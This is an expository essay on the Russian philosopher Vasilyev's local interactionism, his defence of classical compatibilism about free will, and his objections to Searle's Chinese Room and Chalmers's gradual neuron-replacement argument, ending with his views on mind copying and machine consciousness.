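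That reply moves from what people need in order to believe in a cause to what must be true for the cause to act. Normally this would be a mistake. A doctor may need a thermometer to believe that a patient has a fever, but the patient can have the fever without one. Vasilyev can defend the step because his ontology describes only the world as people must believe it to be. His answer to the epiphenomenalist therefore depends on his method, and a critic who wants to know how things are in themselves has no reason to accept it.

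A second worry is that he counts causes twice. If two people each push a door hard enough to close it, either push would have been enough alone. Vasilyev says Vera's case is different, because the non-local causes would not work without her mental states. Those states are also not an independent second cause, since they come with the physical world. He thinks this also means he need not explain how something non-physical could move matter, because the causes of behaviour are all physical. But his view then requires an explanation of how distant physical facts affect the arm, and he has not given one.

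Anton Kuznetsov is broadly sympathetic to the theory. In *Local interactionism* (2016), he agrees with the American philosopher Jaegwon Kim that naturalists cannot solve the problem of mental causation in its traditional form. He regards the phenomenalist approach as the last option. He thinks critics can challenge it only on conceptual grounds, and that the hardest task is to define "local" and "non-local" events without making the theory relative.

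This matters because whether Vera's desire makes a difference would depend on where someone chose to draw the boundary. If we draw it around one neuron, the neurons next to it are non-local, and they affect it without experience playing any part. If we draw it around the whole Earth, the apple tree becomes local.

Vasilyev's book gives a partial answer. He says that mental states are local to the material system that generates them, so the boundary should follow the brain, or whatever part of it produces experience. This would rule out the single neuron and the Earth. But on his theory Vera's brain does not fix what she remembers, because Nina has an identical brain. He therefore has to say that the brain generates Vera's experience while the wider world helps to determine its content, and someone could ask why the wider world is not then part of the generating system.

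Experimental evidence might count against the theory. If the brain's local processes leave some outcomes open, a complete physical description of a person's brain, body and surroundings should sometimes fail to predict what the person does. Nobody can measure a brain that exactly, but this is still a claim about what neurons do.

The book attracted attention in Moscow at once. Philosophers at the Higher School of Economics discussed it on 7 March 2014, according to the Center's *Discussion on "Consciousness and Things"* (2018). A. Mishura and K. Pavlov-Pinus reviewed it the same year, Mishura under the title "Common Sense Strikes Back", and Diana Gasparyan asked in the title of an article whether it is possible to neutralise epiphenomenalism and naturalism. Beavitt thinks the theory's merit lies more in being useful than in being truer than functionalism. He regrets that Vasilyev deals only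 with how minds and bodies interact and says little about how minds interact with one another.

### Free will

Vasilyev's view of desires also shapes his defence of free will. *In defense of classical compatibilism* (Vasilyev, 2016) argues that free will is compatible with determinism, and he expanded the article into a book the next year. He debated the subject with Volkov at a Moscow library in April 2016. In the transcript, *Свобода воли* ("Free Will"; Vasilyev and Volkov, 2017), he defines *determinism* as the view that the world has only one really possible future, so that if its present state recurred exactly, the same events would follow. He accepts determinism, and he finds it odd that, by his estimate, 90% of the philosophers who reconcile it with freedom do not accept it.

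*Classical compatibilism*, which goes back to Thomas Hobbes, John Locke and Hume, holds that a person has freedom of action if they would have acted differently had they wanted to. Vera took the juice freely if she would have taken the Coke had she wanted it. Determinism does not make this false, because it rules out a different action only given the same past and desires. Vasilyev adds that *free will* also requires the person to have made a rational choice.

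Critics reply that being able to act on a different desire is no use to someone who could not have had that desire. A falling ball would be free by this standard, since it would have stayed up had it wanted to. In a more realistic case from Volkov, a father lets his daughter choose between a white puppy and a black one, not knowing that she cannot bear anything black and could never have wanted the other puppy. She takes the white one at once. Vasilyev answered that she has freedom of action in the technical sense, but that her choice is not free, because an irresistible desire can reduce or remove responsibility. Classical compatibilists say only that freedom of action is *necessary* for responsibility. The same answer would apply to the ball, since it makes no rational choice.

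The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt attacked even this weaker claim. A voter chooses candidate A after thinking it over. Unknown to him, a neuroscientist is monitoring his brain and would have made him vote for A if he had been about to choose B. The voter could not have voted for B, but he still seems responsible for his vote. Volkov preferred the reply that the voter could at least have *tried* to vote for B. Vasilyev maintains in his English summary of the 2017 book, *In defense for classic compatibilism*, that such cases do not refute the need for freedom of action, at least for *full* responsibility. This may commit him to the implausible view that the voter is less than fully responsible because of a neuroscientist who never intervened.

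Derk Pereboom, another American philosopher, argues that determinism removes responsibility much as manipulation does. In his first case, neuroscientists control a man by radio and he commits a murder. In the second, they build him from the start to commit it. In the third, other people condition him as a child, and in the fourth he is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. If the first man is not responsible, and no step from one case to the next makes a relevant difference, then nobody in a deterministic world is responsible.

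Vasilyev rejects the first step. He imagines a vandal who destroys works of art whenever no attendant is in the room. In one case, neuroscientists alter the vandal's brain so that he fails to see the attendant, and he attacks an exhibit. In another, they just lure the attendant away. Everyone would blame the vandal in the second case, and Vasilyev sees no important difference between the two, so he holds the vandal responsible in both, though the manipulators share the blame. Volkov objected that hiding the attendant only arranges the situation in which the vandal acts, and that a manipulator who could trigger the attack by pressing a button would be a greater threat. Vasilyev replied that such a button would destroy the vandal's capacity for rational choice, which would excuse him whether or not anyone had manipulated him.

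The museum example shows that being manipulated does not always excuse a person. But the manipulation there changes only what the vandal believes about the room, whereas Pereboom's manipulators also shape how a person reasons or what he cares about. Vasilyev grants in the book that a manipulated person is less responsible than usual, because the person does not know what others are doing to him.

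In his chief argument, Vasilyev argues that people learn to blame others by redirecting the guilt they feel about their own actions, and that guilt is the dissatisfaction of a moral sense that evolved to make people altruistic. Anyone who says determinism rules out responsibility must then say it also rules out having a moral sense, which seems wrong. However, Pereboom could accept that people in a deterministic world would feel guilt and blame one another, and still ask whether anyone would deserve the blame.

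Vasilyev claims that the feeling of having several open options presupposes a belief in determinism. Libertarians, who hold that free will requires determinism to be false, often appeal to the same feeling. Mertsalov (2021), in *The argument from the sense of freedom, and a desperate compatibilism*, examines an argument that believing in determinism instead undermines the sense of freedom and so makes rational choice impossible. He was one of the four commentators when Vasilyev defended his book at the Higher School of Economics, according to the Center's *Discussion "Defense of Classical Compatibilism"* (2018). The Ukrainian philosopher D. P. Sepetyi (2015), in *Психофізичний інтеракціонізм і проблема детермінізму* ("Psychophysical Interactionism and the Problem of Determinism"), compares Vasilyev's theory with a dualism that rejects determinism.

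Vasilyev does not think chance would destroy responsibility either, and he credits the American libertarian Robert Kane with showing this. For example, a footballer who shoots at goal deserves credit for scoring even if chance could have sent the ball slightly to one side, because he had a reason to shoot and acted on it.

Freedom of action matters to Vasilyev because it makes people the causes of their actions through their desires. He therefore has to show that desires can cause actions even if they are not brain states and the physical world is causally closed. Local interactionism is meant to show this by making desires conditions for physical causes to act. He calls the resulting position *ultracompatibilism*, the view that free will is compatible with causal closure as well as with determinism. He adds that classical compatibilism can then accommodate some libertarian intuitions. Vera's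 brain alone does not determine which glass she will take, and her desire determines the choice, although the world as a whole has only one possible future.

A philosopher who rejects the twins argument can still use most of Vasilyev's defence of free will. If Vera's desire for juice is a state of her brain, it can cause her to reach for the glass in the ordinary physical way, and it is still true that she would have taken the Coke if she had wanted it. Only those who share Vasilyev's view that desires are not physical face the harder task of finding a role for them.

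## Could a machine be conscious, according to Vasilyev?

Since 2007, Vasilyev has rejected Searle's argument that a computer could never understand anything just by running a program. In 2021 he also rejected Chalmers's argument that an artificial brain would be just as conscious as the brain it replaced. He therefore leaves open whether a machine could be conscious, but he claims that no purely mechanical system could behave exactly like a person.

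### The Chinese Room and the can of Coca-Cola

Searle's thought experiment concerns programs that answer questions about stories. In an example from Sepetyi (2017), *Can the Chinese Robot Think?*, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives badly burnt, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but any reader knows that he didn't. A computer could also answer correctly if it had enough stored information about how people behave in restaurants.

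Searle imagines doing the computer's job himself. He knows no Chinese, and he sits in a room with a book of Chinese characters and a set of rules for combining them. People outside pass in a story and a question in Chinese. He follows the rules to write an answer and passes it back. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. A computer does only what he does in the room, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

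Some critics replied that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system of man, book and paper does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book, do everything in his head and still not understand Chinese. Chalmers thought that the man's brain would then contain a second mind, which understood Chinese without his knowing.

Vasilyev denies that the room could work as Searle describes, so his objection does not need a second mind. Nobody could write the right answer to "What time is it now?" into the rules in advance. Someone could also put a can of Coca-Cola on the table in the room and ask, in Chinese, what is on the table. The programmers could tell the man to look at the table whenever he sees those characters, and to write certain other characters if he finds a can there. But then he would soon work out what the characters mean, learning Chinese by connecting words with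 things, as Vasilyev (2021) repeats in *Human Mind and Its Carriers*. So either the room cannot answer like a Chinese speaker, or the man inside begins to understand Chinese.

Searle could reply that he doesn't need the room to answer every question. If the man can answer questions about the hamburger perfectly without understanding them, good answers don't prove understanding, even if he can't answer when asked the time. Vasilyev's objection works better against the stronger claim that the room could match a Chinese speaker in any conversation.

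### Would a camera help?

Other critics had suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, so that it could connect its symbols with things. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot's head, where the camera would only send him more symbols. In 2007 Vasilyev objected that this changes the experiment. Searle was supposed to know the whole program, but the robot has an additional program, unknown to him, that relates Chinese characters to what the camera picks up. If he learned that program, he would find out which characters go with which things.

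Sepetyi thinks this misunderstands how a computer uses a camera. The camera needs no program of its own. It changes the state of some memory cells, which the computer handles as numbers, and does not show the computer a table. The man in the robot's head might pass out a sheet with the numbers 235, 245 and 655 and get back one with 123, 545, 36789 and 25. His rules would tell him which characters to write next. He would not know whether the numbers came from a camera or a thermometer, let alone that they stood for a can of Coca-Cola. Sepetyi grants that a clever person might guess what the numbers represented, but the program does not require him to, and he could do so only if he already knew about things like cans.

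That seems a good answer to Vasilyev. The man who looks at the table learns Chinese because he can already see and think, so we can't infer from his success whether a computer in his place would understand anything.

Sepetyi admits that his first argument shows only that running a program is not enough for understanding. The computer and its camera might still understand Chinese together, so he adds a second argument. He imagines two identical computers with identical cameras. The first deals with the world for years while the second stays switched off. A programmer then copies everything in the first computer's memory into the second and turns it on. The two now respond to the same situation in the same way. The second computer has never used its camera, so Sepetyi thinks Searle's argument shows that it understands nothing. He concludes that the first computer understands nothing either,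 because it is in the same state.

A functionalist can reverse this argument. If the experienced computer understands Chinese, the new one will understand it too as soon as the programmer turns it on. Someone who came into existence a minute ago with all of Vera's memories might likewise understand Russian straight away. Sepetyi needs Searle's original argument to rule this out, and the functionalist already rejects that argument.

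According to Sepetyi, the only other way to attribute understanding to the experienced robot is to suppose that it has acquired a mind that grows with experience but does not affect its behaviour. He thinks this would support Searle, because the understanding would come from something beyond the program.

Vasilyev's examples show that a program with no access to its surroundings cannot deal with every question a person can. Sepetyi shows that adding a camera does not make the symbols meaningful to whoever carries out the program. Neither point shows whether a machine with a camera would be conscious. Even if Vasilyev has refuted Searle, he has only removed a reason to think that computers cannot understand, and has not given a reason to think that they can. Vasilyev accepts this and says that the question remains open.

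### Can a machine behave exactly like a person?

In a footnote to his 2009 article, Vasilyev claims that no purely mechanical system can simulate human behaviour exactly. The claim follows from the twins argument, in which Vera and Nina act differently although their brains are identical, whereas a purely mechanical system acts only on its current physical state. Vasilyev still held this view of people in 2021, when he told Reznik that the state of a person's body at one moment does not determine what the person will do next.

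Vasilyev therefore thinks that Searle overestimated what computers can do. Searle denied that a program could understand Chinese, but he allowed that it could perfectly imitate someone who does. Vasilyev denies that it could do either. He also rejects *conscious inessentialism*, the view that anything a conscious being does could in principle be done without consciousness.

Vasilyev could agree with Sepetyi that the two computers would behave alike, just as he agreed with Volkov about identical hard disks. But Sepetyi also raises the possibility that the robot has a mind with memories that its present physical state does not determine, and Vasilyev's view of people is close to this. Sepetyi's imagined mind has no effect on behaviour, however, whereas Vera's memories help to explain why she chooses the juice.

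The question about the time, which Vasilyev mentions in the same footnote, does little to support his claim about exact simulation. The man in the Chinese Room cannot tell the time because his rules do not let him look at a clock, but neither can a person in a cellar without a watch. A machine with a clock can answer correctly from its current state. Vasilyev's claim concerns the influence of a person's past when it makes no difference to the brain, which is much harder to detect.

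Vasilyev made these arguments between 2007 and 2021, before ChatGPT came out in 2022, so what they imply for today's language models has to be inferred. A model with access to a clock and a camera can report the time and identify a can on a table, so such questions are no obstacle to machines in general. This does not refute his objection to Searle, because he said only that rules for manipulating symbols could not supply the answers by themselves.

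The Turing test does not settle the matter either. A judge exchanges written messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Sepetyi wrote in 2017 that no computer had passed, but language models have since passed some versions of the test. Kuznetsov has discussed why it no longer works as it once did, according to hardproblem.ru's *PHILOSOPHY vs ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE* (2026). A machine can fool a judge without behaving exactly as any particular person would. To test Vasilyev's claim, someone would have to reproduce the complete state of a person's brain in a machine and see whether the machine ever acted differently from the person, which nobody can do. But as machines get better at passing for people, any remaining difference must be one that judges tend to miss.

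The claim also does not rule out conscious machines. Vasilyev is talking about *purely mechanical* systems, and a machine whose experiences affected what it did would not be purely mechanical. To find out whether such a machine is possible, we could start with a conscious brain and ask what would happen if we changed what it was made of.

### Why a copy would be someone else

In his 2021 paper, Vasilyev asks whether people could live much longer by moving their minds from the brain to something more durable. Many transhumanists, who want to overcome human biological limits through technology, hope to do this by copying the mind. Vasilyev does not find the idea absurd. According to the psychologist Bernard Baars's *global workspace theory*, a mental content becomes conscious when many specialised parts of the brain can use it. A programmer could in principle give a computer the same arrangement,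 so it might seem possible to copy a mind as one copies a program.

Vasilyev objects that the copy would be a different person. He starts with how we decide whether an ordinary object is the same one as before. The kettle in my kitchen is the one I saw yesterday only if nobody has swapped it for an identical one. It must have followed a single continuous path through space and time. If it vanished for a few moments and an identical kettle appeared in the same spot, that would be a new kettle.

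People are more complicated, because nobody can observe a self the way they observe a kettle. Someone who wakes from a dreamless sleep remembers the previous evening and assumes that the same "I" was there. Vasilyev thinks the idea of a lasting self arises from reflection on such memories. But memories can be false, and they could exactly match another person's past. The sleeper is the same person as the night before because their experiences then and now belong to one continuous stream. A brain produces that stream and distinguishes it from other people's, so the stream cannot outlast the brain unless the brain gradually turns into something else.

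So if a technician copied Vera's mind onto a computer, Vera would still be in her old brain and the computer would contain at most her double. Destroying her brain afterwards would not move her into the computer. For the same reason, Vasilyev thinks a traveller would not survive as the replica made by a teleportation machine. The British philosopher Derek Parfit discussed such machines, which would create an exact physical and psychological replica of the traveller somewhere else.

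Vasilyev thinks moving to another body is *physically* impossible in our world, though it is *logically* possible because it involves no contradiction. We can easily imagine waking up in another body, but he points out that we can also imagine flying without equipment, which the laws of nature prevent.

Swinburne thinks we need a soul to explain personal identity. He argues that if surgeons put the two halves of a brain into two bodies, we could not tell from the physical facts where the original person had gone. Vasilyev answers that this already assumes the mind is independent of the brain. In practice, he says, the person would go with the left half, which usually handles language and reflection. If the two halves were alike, he thinks there must have been two selves from the start. This is hard to accept, since it means that someone with a symmetrical brain would be two selves even without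 surgery.

Deep sleep is also a problem for Vasilyev. He accepts that consciousness can disappear in deep sleep, so the stream must continue without the sleeper's awareness. This fits his belief in unconscious qualia, but it is harder to believe that any experience continues under a deep anaesthetic. If the stream stops, the patient who wakes up should be a new person, like the kettle that appears after a gap. Vasilyev could say that the brain's survival is enough, but then the stream would not need to be continuous.

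His twins argument even casts doubt on whether the copy would be Vera's psychological double. If memories depend on a person's real history as well as on the brain, a perfect copy of Vera's brain might not remember the summers Vera spent in her grandmother's garden, because the copy has existed for only a few minutes.

### Replacing the brain piece by piece

Vasilyev finds gradual replacement more promising. The body already replaces molecules and cells without ending anyone's life, so Vera's stream of experience might continue if surgeons replaced her neurons one at a time with artificial parts.

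Searle's argument suggests that Vera's consciousness would fade as the biological material disappeared. If computers lack understanding even when they behave as people do, the difference may lie in what they are made of. Vasilyev finds this reasoning odd, because the man in the Chinese Room plays the part of a computer but is made of the same material as everyone else.

Chalmers argues that Vera's experience would stay the same. Suppose the surgeons leave some of her old neurons in place beside the artificial parts and install a switch between them. She looks at a tomato, which looks red when the neurons are working. If the artificial parts made it look blue, flipping the switch repeatedly would make her experience jump between red and blue. Chalmers calls this *dancing qualia*. But the artificial parts do exactly what the neurons did, so Vera's behaviour cannot change, and she would go on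 describing a red tomato, unable to report that anything had happened. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes her experience would not change. According to Vasilyev, a manuscript of Chalmers's next book showed that he still believed in the argument about 25 years after he first made it.

Vasilyev finds a hidden premise in the argument, that artificial parts could reproduce Vera's behaviour without her consciousness playing any causal role. If her consciousness does make its own contribution to her behaviour, engineers have two ways to deal with it.

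They could build that contribution into the artificial parts. Vera would behave as before, but consciousness would no longer contribute anything, and Vasilyev thinks it would be simpler to suppose that she was no longer conscious. She would still talk about her inner life, as a philosophical zombie would.

Or they could reproduce only what the neurons contribute physically and hope that the new parts also produce the experiences needed for the rest, though nobody knows whether those parts would. If her experience faded or changed, Vera might start to behave quite differently. Chalmers could then no longer appeal to the absurdity of a person whose experience changes while her behaviour stays the same.

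Vasilyev's reply works better for the second design than for the first. Suppose the surgeons have replaced only part of Vera's visual system, and the new part sends the rest of her brain exactly the signals the neurons used to send. Vera is not yet a zombie. She can still think about the tomato, and it is hard to believe that she would not notice its colour vanish. Vasilyev could say that the rest of her brain responds to her experiences as well as to the signals, so she might notice after all. But then the engineers would not have preserved her behaviour.

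Vasilyev thinks Chalmers's argument would be more plausible if one of three theories were true. If the identity theory is true, artificial parts could realise the same functions in another material. If epiphenomenalism is true, consciousness contributes nothing that the artificial parts would have to replace. If panpsychism is true, experience may underlie the artificial parts too. So anyone confident that gradual replacement would be safe should regard one of these theories as the most promising.

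Vasilyev finds serious problems in all three theories. He repeats his earlier objections to the identity theory and epiphenomenalism. He adds that panpsychism fits common sense even worse and is hard to reconcile with the accepted view that the brain produces consciousness. Its supporters also have to explain how the tiny experiences of quarks and photons could combine into a human one.

He concludes that nobody can now predict what gradual replacement would do. A person would certainly survive if the new parts were indistinguishable from the old ones, but he admits that we knew this from the start. With electronic parts, consciousness might disappear, or the person might survive but change so much that they could hardly recognise themselves.

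Kuznetsov is also cautious. *How Should We Think About Artificial Intelligence Consciousness?* (hardproblem.ru, 2026) summarises a lecture in which he treats AI as a new case of the problem of other minds and says that there is neither a theory of consciousness nor a reliable test that could settle it. He thinks a gradual change in our concept of consciousness will probably do more to resolve the question than a scientific discovery. If he is right, people may come to call robots conscious without learning what would happen to Vera's experience as the surgeons replaced her neurons.
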